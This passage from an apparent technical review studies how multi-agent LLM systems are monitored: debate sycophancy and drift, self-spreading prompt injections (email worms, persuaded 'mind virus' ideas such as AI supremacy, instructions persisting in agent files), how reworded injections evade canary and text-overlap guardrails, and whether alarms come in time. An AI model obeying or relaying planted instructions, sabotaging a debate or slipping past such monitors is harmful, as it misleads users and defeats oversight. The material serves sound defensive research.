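For such cases, *RAudit* (2026) proposes measuring the quality of the agents' reasoning separately from how far apart their answers are. If the reasoning is good but the agents still disagree, the system reports which answers remain in dispute, what evidence is missing, and one question that would settle the matter, instead of forcing a decision. In the price example, that question might be whether the supplier's figure is for one item or a box of twelve. The purchasing manager could answer in a minute a question that the agents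 could otherwise debate until they reached the cap.

### Does sycophancy make debates longer?

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) argue in *CONSENSAGENT* that sycophancy makes debates longer, because agents that copy one another need extra rounds to reach a conclusion. They studied pairs of agents that debated until they agreed or five rounds had passed. Sycophancy should also shorten debates if agents agree in order to please.

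The paper's own breakdown only partly supports the claim that sycophancy lengthens debates. In most of the sycophantic cases, the agents agreed on a wrong answer within one or two rounds, which shortens a debate, and the agent that gave way offered nearly the same explanation as the other. The only cases that clearly add rounds are another 10% to 15%, in which the agents kept copying each other's answers, so that "mother" against "grandmother" became "grandmother" against "mother".

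The averages for the GPT-4o pairs do not show a link either. One of the two question sets with the longest debates (3.3 rounds) had the least sycophancy of the six sets (21%). The set with the shortest debates (2.4 rounds) had 29%. Six averages are too few to settle the question, but they do not support the idea that an operator can detect sycophancy from the length of a debate.

*CONSENSAGENT* checks debates for stalling and sycophancy, and rewrites the question when it detects either. It treats a debate as stalled when most agents keep their answers from one round to the next without reaching consensus, and flags sycophancy when agents swap answers or copy explanations. The stall trigger fired in 3% to 7% of debates, and the sycophancy triggers in 15% to 40%. If these triggers are reasonably accurate, deadlock was much rarer than sycophancy.

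Rewriting the question improved accuracy, and agents usually agreed within one or two rounds afterwards. Although sycophancy fell, debates with the rewrite took more rounds in total than ordinary debates on five of the six question sets. On HotpotQA, for example, they took 3.11 rounds, compared with 2.60 for ordinary debates.

The rewriting may have worked mainly because the questions were unclear. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang reviewed the wrong answers and failures to agree, and attributed half to agents misunderstanding the prompt, 40% to ambiguous instructions and 10% to differences in format. Two debaters who interpret "large price change" differently could disagree for fifty rounds even if neither was stubborn or sycophantic. If many debates about the same type of question reach the cap, the wording of the question is a good thing to check first.

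### Drift after the agents have agreed

A debate that continues after agreement can also get worse. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents running Llama 3.1 70B discuss each task for seven turns, although in 99% of cases they first agreed within two. To measure what the rest of the discussion did, the researchers scored the group's solution after every turn, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. The change in turn r is

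focus in turn r = score after turn r − score after turn r − 1.

A debate has *problem drift* if these changes add up to less than zero over a series of turns. If the score goes from 1 to 0 and stays there, the sum is −1. If it later returns to 1, the sum is 0 again and the debate has recovered.

Drift occurred at some point in roughly 7% to 16% of debates on reasoning and knowledge questions, and in 75% to 89% of debates on summarising, paraphrasing and translation. The higher range is weaker evidence of a problem because these tasks have no single right answer, and the score falls a little whenever a new wording is less similar to the reference text. The share of drifting debates that recovered ranged from 8.5% in translation to 45.4% in ethics.

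For most multiple-choice questions, the extra turns did not change whether the answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, 51.7% of debates were right throughout and 35.7% were wrong throughout. Another 4.0% improved between the first and last turns, and 8.7% got worse. Under majority voting, accuracy fell by an average of 4.65 percentage points over seven turns.

The formula for "problem drift" counts any loss of accuracy, even when the agents stay on the question. Eight people read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and labelled what had gone wrong, with more than one label allowed. The most common label was lack of progress, which covers repetition and circular discussion, in 60 cases. They marked low-quality feedback in 45 cases, and going off topic or ignoring instructions in only 35. In 29 cases they found no recognisable fault.

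Repetition alone cannot lower the score, because the score drops only if the answer changes. Becker and colleagues noticed that once a conversation had become redundant, agents tended to propose small changes just to have something to say, and some of these changes made good answers worse. In the price example, three debaters who had agreed on "send" with four rounds left might switch to "warn" over a trivial point.

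The right answers aren't known during a live debate, so Becker and colleagues tested whether a model could detect drift by comparing the solutions from consecutive turns. On MMLU-Pro, the model caught 57% of the drift and wrongly flagged 8% of the other turns, but only 15% of its flags were correct. This figure is low mostly because drift was rare. A seven-turn debate had an average of 0.14 turns in which the answer got worse. Since seven turns have six steps between them, that is about 1 step in 43.

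Regenerating the turns that the judge flagged reduced the average loss from 4.65 points to 2.59. Ending the debates when the agents first agreed might have avoided most of the loss without extra computation, but Becker and colleagues point out that this would also lose the gains from debates that improve later.

### What to record beside the round count

To explain why a debate was long, an operator needs the log of every answer and unreadable reply that is already needed to check for capitulation. The log should also record votes to stop, separately from answers, and the reason the debate ended, such as agreement, a deadlock rule, the cap or a technical error. A program can then detect unanimous debates that nobody stopped and debates that a missing answer kept open.

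The same records also provide several useful counts without anyone having to read the debate. For an early-warning model, Pitre, Hou and colleagues count how often an agent returns to an answer it had dropped, how many agents still hold their blind answer, how often the majority changes and how many rounds the group has spent divided. In the price example, it would also help to record whether any new evidence entered the debate in each round. Three rounds of unchanged answers mean something different when the agents have just received a new invoice than when they have had the same web page since the start.

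None of these counts can show whether another round would have helped. To test this, the company could take the debates that reach the cap on an ordinary day, about 10, and have a person establish the right decision for each. It would then continue the debates for three more rounds and run a control without peers for the same number of rounds. If the continued debates produce more corrections than collapses, and do better than the control, the cap is ending debates too early. If the answers stay the same, or change without becoming more accurate, the debates had stalled. After 20 days the company would have about 200 cases. If about 30 were corrections (15%) and 8 were collapses (4%), the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

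The company could check for obstruction by rerunning a stalled debate three times, each time replacing a different debater with a fresh copy that has seen only the question and the summary. If the debate settles only when Debater 1 is replaced, and repeat runs give the same result, Debater 1 was probably keeping the debate open. Someone would still have to read its messages to learn whether it was sabotaging the debate or was the only debater to detect that the price could not be right.

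## Does a recognisable string follow an injected instruction as it spreads?

A canary string shows where a piece of text went, but an instruction can spread without its original text. An agent may copy the instruction word for word, shorten it in a summary, paraphrase it, or adopt its aim and pass on something different. If each rewording weakens an instruction, the ones that spread furthest may usually be those that agents copy exactly, which a canary can track. A tester can check both claims by recording whether the canary is still there and whether the instruction still works.

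Suppose the company in the price example puts a harmless test instruction, with a canary inside it, on a copy of the supplier's page. The instruction is to add a test address to every report. Four things can happen:

| | The instruction still works | The instruction no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| **Canary present** | The reader agent copies the whole line into memory, and the sender agent adds the address | The reader agent quotes the line, canary included, in a warning, and the sender agent ignores the instruction |
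| **Canary absent** | The reader agent writes that the supplier wants its accounts office copied in, and the sender agent adds the address | The reader agent records only the prices |

A canary search is correct when the reader agent copies the whole line or records only the prices, but it wrongly flags the warning and misses the reworded request.

### Exact copying in 2024

The early demonstrations relied on exact copying. In the 2024 study Morris II, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi attacked email assistants that look up old messages before writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the planted text included an instruction to copy that text. An assistant automatically stored the incoming message, later retrieved it and repeated it in a new email, which the next assistant also stored. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees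 of the energy company Enron and ran in a controlled setting, not on public email systems.

Matching text is an excellent way to detect an injected instruction that spreads by repetition. Cohen and colleagues counted an instruction as copied if its exact wording survived. Their guardrail compared each outgoing reply with the stored messages. On their test data, it caught every copy and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the other replies.

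*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied self-copying instructions inside single pipelines of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructions were planted in emails, PDFs and web pages. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. A self-copying instruction could go further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history.

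In the tests of scams, malware and false content, a run counted as compromised only if the last agent produced the harmful output without showing the copied text. A canary search limited to finished answers would therefore have missed every successful attack in these tests. The messages between agents still contained the text, so an operator has to search those too. Lee and Tiwari list incomplete copying as one reason attacks failed. A canary could survive in an incomplete copy even though the instruction no longer worked.

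Lee and Tiwari also tested a defence called LLM Tagging, in which software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving agent can tell it came from another agent and not from the user. Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. A second defence, which inserts a special symbol into text from other agents, let through 76% of attacks after they adapted their attack to it. The two defences together stopped every attack. Tagging combined with an order never to modify the user's instructions let through 3%. These attacks were handwritten and the models are old, so the results for combined defences may not hold against an automated search for better attacks.

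Like a record of origin, a tag appears on clean messages as well, so it can't serve as an alarm.

### When the wording changes and the instruction still works

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) measured copying and obedience separately in a relay of three email agents. A planted message told the first agent to add seven to the ticket number in each new email, write the result on its own line, and include the procedure in its reply. Each agent received a different ticket number, so none could succeed by copying an earlier result. Xiao counted the first agent's reply as working only if both later agents correctly added seven to their own ticket numbers.

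With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 replies worked. GPT-6.1 Sol did not do the sum once in 216 outputs. Xiao then tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail from the same line of research as Morris II, which scores how much of a reply's wording overlaps with the stored messages. It is more tolerant than a canary search, because a few changed words do not prevent a match. These are the results for Luna:

| DonkeyRail threshold | Working replies caught | Legitimate replies flagged |
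|---|---|---|
| Default | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 |
| Stricter | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 |

The stricter threshold had raised no false alarms on another 192 legitimate replies, but those came from different request templates. Even the default result is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the share of working replies caught runs from 35% to 77%.

At the default threshold, DonkeyRail wrongly flagged 68 of the 96 replies to requests to quote a message or reuse a template, but only 2 of the 96 replies to other requests. If 1 reply in 1,000 carried a working instruction, about 1 alarm in 630 would be correct with this mix of requests, and about 1 in 37 if nobody asked for quotations or templates. A company whose agents routinely quote documents would get little use from such a detector.

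An exact search would have done worse. The original code labelled a message as infected if it contained a fixed phrase about role play. That phrase appeared in none of the 32 working replies from Xiao's two evaluations. Xiao had reworded or rearranged most of the planted messages, so many of them may never have contained the phrase.

DonkeyRail's AUROC was 0.998 on data with the original labels. For separating working replies from legitimate ones, its AUROC was 0.53 across the two evaluations, barely better than guessing. The two sets of messages differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Xiao also used only one simple task and gave each reply directly to the next agent, which makes spread easier than in an ordinary inbox.

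### Ideas that agents adopt

An agent may also pass on an idea because another agent has persuaded it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, EPFL and Anthropic, studied this kind of spread. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One of them began with instructions to hold and spread an idea, and could only send messages. The ideas included whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people.

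Papadopoulos and colleagues used a judge model, rather than string matching, to decide which agents had adopted an idea. At the end of a run, each ordinary agent received a message saying that its context was about to be wiped and that it had one more turn to record what mattered to it. The judge then scored the agent's private memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection.

Scoring agents on whale welfare took much more than counting words. An agent that used diving and surfacing as metaphors for coding scored 0, and one that only retold another agent's whale story scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to take up the cause independently, for example by proposing specific conservation measures. A search for "whale" would have flagged the retold story along with those proposals. Searching for the first agent's wording instead could have missed a new conservation plan that was worded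 differently.

The memory files were an imperfect measure too. DeepSeek V3.2 did not write about AI welfare in its memory, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to limited ability. A low score might mean either that an agent rejected the idea or that it failed to take notes.

The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideas spread more widely. Few agents adopted any idea when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest.

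A second experiment used a chain of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some of the planted messages asked for an action, from writing a short advertisement to deleting files. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally susceptible to these, although neither had adopted AI supremacy in the coding team. An operator therefore can't infer from one test that a model resists every kind of message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. In one case it found the planted message in its own instruction file and told the other agent that it would not pass the message on.

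In the chain, adding a short warning paragraph to an agent's standing instructions gave nearly complete protection. The warning described self-spreading ideas and instructed the agent not to comply with a request to do something and pass it on. With it, none of the four action messages spread, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then ran an automated search for messages that could get past the warning. In more than 150 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, they found none that spread beyond one agent. This is good evidence for one model in a simple setting. They tested the warning in the chain, not in the coding team, and accept that a more sophisticated message might succeed.

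The warning concerns the request to pass something on, so it does not depend on how an attack is worded. For the same reason, it could also stop agents from passing on legitimate instructions. If the purchasing manager asks for delivery terms in every future report, the agents should pass that instruction on, and the company would have to check that they still do.

### What happens to the wording over several steps

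Messages can change meaning and keep spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed some of the ideas through ten steps of the chain. One message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and became a custom of agents treating one another as real. Another started out about American dominance and ended as a concern for the Linux computers the agents ran on.

Such cases don't fit the four-case table, because a different instruction has replaced the original and is spreading. A canary search would find nothing, and a judge model that checked only for the original aim might also classify the spread as over.

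There is also evidence that exact copying carries instructions further. When Papadopoulos and colleagues selected messages for their ability to spread over several steps, agents tended to copy the successful ones word for word. All four action messages survived a 20-step test, though two stayed mostly identical to the original and two changed considerably. Some of the changed versions then spread better than the original in a one-step test. The 20-step test deleted all other files between meetings, so it is a poor guide to how text changes in a busy workplace.

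Even a small chance of losing the canary at each step compounds over a long chain. If each agent that passes on a working instruction keeps its canary 90% of the time, the canary survives seven steps only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A pipeline with two or three agents loses it much less often.

An injected instruction can keep its wording when it is stored in a file. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first released as *ClawWorm*) tested agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that loads certain text files into an agent's instructions at the start of every session. In all 90 trials, an instruction planted in one of these files was still there after five restarts. In chains of up to five steps, instructions that travelled through fixed web pages or software packages lasted an average of 4.1 and 4.8 steps respectively. When agents had to write out the instruction themselves, it lasted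 an average of 3.0 steps, and its tone weakened from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion. A string search is therefore better suited to stored files than to conversations.

Exact wording survives less reliably in files that agents write for other people. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants had private memories and were connected only by the documents their users exchanged. Infected assistants reproduced the planted belief in 69% of the documents they wrote but the instruction word for word in only 55%, so at least a fifth of the documents that carried the belief lacked the exact instruction. The attacker in these tests had outside help keeping the text intact, and the wording may survive less often without it.

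Influence can also pass between agents without any text that reveals it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that a bias weakened but persisted along a chain of six agents, although no message named its subject.

### Tracing attempts on Moltbook

Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, include attempts to spread messages outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined an archive of about 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign and searched the remaining 700,000 or so posts for phrases used to ask agents to repeat a message or change their instructions. A judge model reviewed the 35,000 matches and classified about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something.

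They then looked for related posts by distinctive links and names, by shared sequences of words, and by similarity of meaning. All three methods found essentially the same groups of posts. This is encouraging for string searches, since searching for a marker taken from a known post worked about as well as comparing meaning. But the first step had selected posts that contained explicit requests to spread, so the analysis might have missed ideas that passed between agents without such a request.

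Finding the same text in many places did not prove that it had passed from agent to agent. The most prominent group of matching posts promoted a Moltbook forum and asked readers to repeat the invitation in their own posts. Seven accounts wrote most of these posts at closely matched times, so one person was probably running them. A few other agents repeated the invitation, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts went quiet. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign that the message had spread any further.

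The one partial exception was a mock religion for agents, whose posts continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. The religion was also popular with people online, so human users may have told their agents about it. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no such message had spread successfully on Moltbook by then. In their own local copy of the site, no text-only message spread from the first infected agent to a second. The first agent's reposts mixed the message with other topics, which weakened it.

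The timing of the posts was as informative to an operator as the matching text. A log of who wrote each message, when, and what that agent had read beforehand can help distinguish one sender posting many messages from a chain of infected agents.

### What canaries can do in live use

A defender cannot put a canary in an unknown attacker's text, so the stage-by-stage canary results come from test injections. A live attack may behave differently. In live use, an operator can still use leak canaries, mark incoming documents, search for details of known attacks, and run regular tests.

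Markers in incoming documents often survive ordinary processing. Chocron and colleagues tested 30 visible markers in web pages to see which reached the agent's model. The eight most successful each got through more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had first extracted the page's content. If a page had three such markers, each with an independent 60% chance, at least one would get through 94% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a short summary may drop all three together.

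In the price example, a mark from the supplier's page would be normal in the shared memory but suspicious in a report about a different supplier. Marks can also help reconstruct a document's route after another alarm goes off.

Once the company discovers an attack, it can search every memory record and message for a detail the attack depends on, such as the attacker's address. This could find the reworded request that a canary search would miss, although someone has to read the matches to separate requests from warnings. There may be no such detail if the attacker only wants the debaters to choose "send". In that case, the company needs a detector that analyses the arguments, such as one of the graph-based detectors.

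Regular tests can measure how far to trust the canary itself. The company could plant a marked instruction with a harmless action that it can verify separately, as Xiao did with the ticket numbers. Suppose that 200 test runs give these results:

| | Action carried out | Action not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **Canary found** | 40 | 10 |
| **Canary not found** | 20 | 130 |

The canary appears in 40 of the 60 runs in which the instruction worked, so it misses a third of them. Those 40 runs account for 80% of its 50 matches. The company should repeat the test after changing a model or prompt. If a new model rewords more of what it reads, the canary might appear in only 20 of 60 runs in which the instruction worked. The pipeline would then look safer to anyone counting only canaries, although just as many instructions were getting through.

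## Do alarms come in time, and does acting on them help?

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes before the harmful step and the response does more good than leaving the agents alone. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee either condition. Timing is the main difficulty with prompt injection, because an agent may act on a planted instruction almost as soon as it reads it. Debates leave more time to respond, but stopping or correcting them can do more damage than the original problem.

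### From reading an injection to acting on it

In Wang's tests, agents running GPT-4o-mini typically carried out a planted instruction one step (one tool call) after reading it. The average was 1.25 steps and the longest delay was 2. GPT-5-mini took 3.0 steps on average in the few runs where an attack succeeded. Most DeepSeek agents that obeyed did so within 2 or 3 steps, but some took up to 12 because they finished the user's whole task first.

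A monitor that watched closely for only two steps after an agent read a web page would suit GPT-4o-mini but miss the slow DeepSeek runs. Checking each risky action just before it happens is safer, however long ago the agent read the page. For example, the software can hold an email until the check has finished.

Many monitors read a step only after the agent has taken it. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to audit runs this way. After each step, the model reads the record so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that halts it before the next step. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Its alarms were about three times closer to that step than those of the best commercial model in the comparison. An early alarm leaves time to correct a faulty calculation before other agents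 rely on it, but if the decisive error is sending an email to an attacker, the alarm comes after the email has gone.

### Why the drift classifier failed on new attacks

Wang also tested whether agents wander from their task before they do harm. The measure, called drift, compares the words in each step with the words in the task description, giving more weight to rare words. It is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no words in common. The next table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini when the planted instruction was already in memory:

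| Step | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the memory | 0.563 | 0.571 |
| 2. Send the report the user asked for | 0.714 | 0.747 |
| 3. Send a report to the attacker | does not occur | 0.868 |

The first two steps look almost the same with and without an attack. An alarm set at 0.8 would have sounded only at the harmful email.

This helps explain why Wang's classifier had an AUROC of 0.853 on familiar attack scenarios but only 0.39 to 0.57 on new ones. Its most important feature, with about a third of the total weight, was the average drift after the agent read the canary. That average includes the harmful step, so the classifier was largely detecting harm that had already happened. An operator also could not calculate the average during a real attack, because real attacks carry no canary.

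The classifier also relied on which model was running, but which models were easiest to attack changed between scenarios. DeepSeek followed all 8 instructions that arrived in a tool's output but none of the 24 that were in memory from the start. A classifier that had learned to associate DeepSeek with successful attacks would give those 24 harmless runs high scores, which could push its AUROC below 0.5. Drift at the last step also rose by 0.35 in one scenario but only 0.05 in another. One of the four scenarios had only two successful attacks, so its score means little.

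Counting the reports sent may be more useful. GPT-4o-mini sent an average of 1.26 reports in compromised runs and 0.57 in clean ones, because it usually sent the attacker's email in addition to the user's. In the price example, a limit of one email per note would block a second email before it left. The limit would not help if the sender agent added the attacker's address to the first email.

### Warnings one round ahead

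Pitre, Hou and colleagues tested whether the record of answers can predict trouble in a debate one round before it starts. They used 304 debates in 152 pairs, each with one debate that ended right and one that ended wrong on the same question. GPT-6 Luna read the debates without knowing the outcomes and marked the round in which each of three errors began:

- *Premature consensus*: the agents settle on an answer without checking it.
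- *Failed recovery after disagreement*: the agents never resolve a visible disagreement on its merits.
- *Failed recovery after a missing answer*: an agent gives no answer, and later gives none again or copies another agent's without engaging with the evidence.

The predictor was a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, here 300. It used 40 features based on the round number and the agents' answers and stated confidence, and it read no messages. To test it, the researchers repeatedly left out one pair, trained on the rest, and predicted the pair they had left out. These are the AUROCs, with the blind round counted as round 1:

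| Method | Premature consensus | After disagreement | After a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn from round 2 onwards | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Warn when an answer changes | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Warn when the answers are split | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Round number and split combined | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

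A score below 0.5 means that a method usually ranks safe cases above the ones it should flag. The rule based on the round number does this because the test's data for each debate stop once the error has begun, and errors often begin at the first revision. Most of the later rounds in the data therefore come from debates that never had the error, so a late round is a sign of safety.

Reversing that rule, so that it warns only after the blind round, gives 0.67, 0.73 and 0.74. These scores are close to those for round number and split combined, so the split adds little. Part of the random forest's score therefore also comes from knowing that errors start early, which does not help an operator decide *which* debates to worry about.

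Results for whole debates are more informative. A warning here counts as correct only if it came before the error began:

| | Premature consensus | After disagreement | After a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates with the error | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Recall, random forest | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| Precision, random forest | 60% | 52% | 88% |
| Recall, split answers | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Precision, split answers | 45% | 46% | 32% |

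In their introduction, Pitre, Hou and colleagues claim "very high recall" for early warnings, but the random forest's recall is a moderate 69% to 74%. Only the split rule has very high recall, and it warns about nearly every debate, so its precision is almost the same as the share of debates with the error. The introduction also lists persistent wrong framing and oscillating consensus among the errors, but the experiment tested neither.

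The forest did best on the third error, with 88% precision and 74% recall. A rule that warns whenever an agent gives no answer did about as well overall, with 74% precision and 92% recall. For failed recovery after disagreement, the forest wrongly warned about roughly half of the debates without that error.

A warning that correctly identifies an error may not predict a wrong answer either. In the 304 debates, the three errors were almost as common in debates that reached the right answer as in those that reached a wrong one. But elsewhere in the same paper, premature consensus appears in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, though biased labelling of the failed debates may exaggerate this gap. An operator who acted on every correct warning would interrupt many debates that would have reached the right answer.

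### Collapses prevented and corrections lost

To measure the effect of interrupting a debate, an operator has to count both the good and the bad changes the debate would have made. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports both counts for debates among three copies of the same model on difficult exam questions. Each debate had a blind round and three revisions. When GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions, majority accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the majority changed from right to wrong on 6 questions (collapses) and from wrong to right on 5 (corrections).

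Across 6,925 debates with six models, Li and colleagues found 253 collapses. The correct majority first broke in the first revision in 149 of them (58.9%), in the second in 47, and in the third in 57. An alarm that starts checking at the second revision is therefore late for most collapses, and one that checks only the first revision misses about four in ten.

Waiting makes the alarm more accurate, but it was most accurate only once the debate was over. The AUROC for predicting which debates would collapse was 0.669 with only the blind answers, 0.768 after the first revision, and 0.846 with all three rounds of answers.

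The simplest way to prevent collapses is to freeze every debate at its blind majority and ignore the revisions. Li and colleagues could test this on saved debates, since they already knew both the first and last majorities. They scored the result as

U = w × (collapses prevented) − (corrections lost),

where w is the number of lost corrections that would be as bad as one collapse. On the 6,525 debates run with four small open models, freezing prevented 251 collapses and lost 804 corrections. If the two are equally bad, w is 1 and U is −553, a loss of 8.5 percentage points in accuracy. Freezing breaks even when

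251w = 804, so w = 3.2.

A collapse would have to be about 3.2 times as bad as a lost correction for freezing to pay. The figure depends heavily on the model, as dividing corrections by collapses for each one shows:

| Model | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | 9.2 |
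| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | 23.7 |
| All four | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | 3.2 |

Qwen3-4B accounts for more than half of the lost corrections. A company using Llama-3.1-8B would want to freeze if it cared even slightly more about avoiding collapses than about keeping corrections, while one using Qwen3-8B would almost never want to freeze.

A weight much above 1 is hard to justify in most cases, because a collapse and a lost correction both leave the group with a wrong answer. The harm depends on what that answer is. In the price example, sending a false price may be far worse than holding a correct one for an hour. A higher weight would make sense if collapses mostly ended in "send" and lost corrections mostly left the note on "hold". The company could check its records for this, or instead weight each kind of wrong decision by the harm it does.

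Li and colleagues tried a rule for freezing only the risky debates, which scored risk by how easily a model changed its answers under pressure before the debate. They tuned the rule on three models and tested it on the fourth. No setting that froze any debates improved accuracy on the three tuning models, so the tuned rule never froze one.

Another rule froze a debate when its majority changed in the first revision. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. The gain of 1.4 points could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.3. Freezing every debate did slightly better, preventing 129 collapses and losing 97 corrections. Freezing looked good because collapses were more common than corrections in this set, not because of how the rule chose which debates to freeze.

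Reasoning models also produce both collapses and corrections. When gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, collapses fell from 43 to 33 in 2,000 debates and corrections fell from 78 to 49. With more capable models, debate may correct fewer wrong answers and make fewer right answers wrong, but these tests covered only open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Right answers that disappear

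Freezing preserves the blind majority, but the right answer may belong to a minority. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tracked what happens to these answers in debates among four agents. The figures are averages over four ways of choosing the agents and five sets of questions:

| | Blind round | 1st revision | 2nd | 3rd | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent is right | 84.0% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
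| The majority is right | 76.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| An agent is right but outvoted | 7.9% | 7.2% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| All agents agree | 66.5% | 72.1% | 86.1% | 91.7% | 95.8% |

By the fifth revision, correct minority answers had almost disappeared. Some had become the majority answer, and the majority's accuracy rose by 2.1 points. But the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell by 4.7 points, more than twice the majority's gain.

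Zhao and colleagues separate these effects with a formula:

gain over the blind vote = recovered answers + newly found answers − damaged answers.

In one test with 300 questions, the majority was right on 217 in the blind round, and a minority held the right answer on another 35. Debate recovered 16 of those 35, found 2 right answers that no agent had given, and damaged 6 answers that the majority had right before the debate. The net gain was 12 questions, or 4 percentage points, but debate failed to recover the other 19 minority answers.

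Larger groups may lose correct minority answers more often. In the debates that Pitre, Hou and colleagues collected, the final answer was wrong even though a minority of agents had the right one in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% of those with seven. A right minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.9% of debates with three agents and 2.5% of those with seven. The larger groups also included different models, so size may not explain the whole change.

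Stopping at once would not have saved these answers. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step after every round, a vote with a judge to break ties, accuracy was 76.5% on the blind answers and 78.5% after three revisions. A better approach is to let the debate continue but keep every distinct blind answer, with its reasons, for a later check. This takes negligible storage, and the lone "hold" in the price example would remain available even after all three debaters had switched to "send".

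### When an accurate alarm does harm

Intervening in what an agent does next can lower its success rate. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic model that watched single agents and, when it predicted failure, either undid the last action and let the agent retry or added a warning. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on held-out records. But in live use on questions that require several facts, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to about 53%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%.

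Vasudev and colleagues describe the result with three rates. The failure rate without intervention is p. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if

p > d/(r + d).

Intervention did help on simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B usually failed. In a 50-task pilot, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%, so the threshold was 82% and the predicted gain about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, adding a warning raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

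If the company intervenes only after an alarm, p in the formula becomes the share of debates with an alarm that would otherwise end wrong. Suppose that 10% of all debates would end wrong, and that an intervention recovers 30% of those and disrupts 5% of the others. The threshold for p is then 0.05/0.35, or 14%. Intervening in every debate would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. If 20% of the debates with an alarm would otherwise end wrong, intervening only in debates with an alarm would raise their accuracy by 2 points.

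Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's reaction to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. Their results suggest that false alarms matter too. An intervention can disrupt only a run that would have succeeded, so a critic that never interrupted such runs would cause no disruptions. When they simulated perfect alarms, success rose by 4 to 8 points. The real critic was barely better than equally frequent interventions at random moments (51% against 49% for Qwen-3-8B), so its high test score evidently did not carry over to live decisions.

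Nearly all the harm on the question-answering tasks came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to answer correctly. This is a reason to wait before intervening, but an injection must be stopped within one step. The software can therefore wait when it suspects a reasoning error. When it suspects an injection, it can hold one risky action without telling the agent that its reasoning has failed.

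### Choosing a response

| Response | In the price example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the debate and use the blind majority | Loses corrections |
| Verify | Compare the price with a recent invoice | Needs evidence from outside the debate |
| Ask again independently | Give fresh debaters the question without the others' answers | Useless if they all read the same poisoned record |
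| Quarantine | Lock the memory record and hold the email | Delays clean notes |
| Call a person | The purchasing manager decides | Takes staff time |

Stopping agents makes more sense when they are about to take a dangerous action than when they are debating. An operator can usually send a delayed email later, but ending a debate early leaves in place any errors the agents would have corrected by continuing.

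Verification has the best chance of rescuing a right answer held by a minority of agents, provided that agents can use the evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested whether they can, using questions where agents had proposed both right and wrong answers. They gave an agent either a sound or an unsound argument of the same length, with every mention of the answer removed. The agent's odds on the right answer were typically at least seven times higher after the sound argument than after the unsound one. The test used two small models, and no attacker wrote the unsound arguments. Pitre, Hou and colleagues recommend checking evidence when a warning predicts premature consensus, but they did not test whether this improves the answers.

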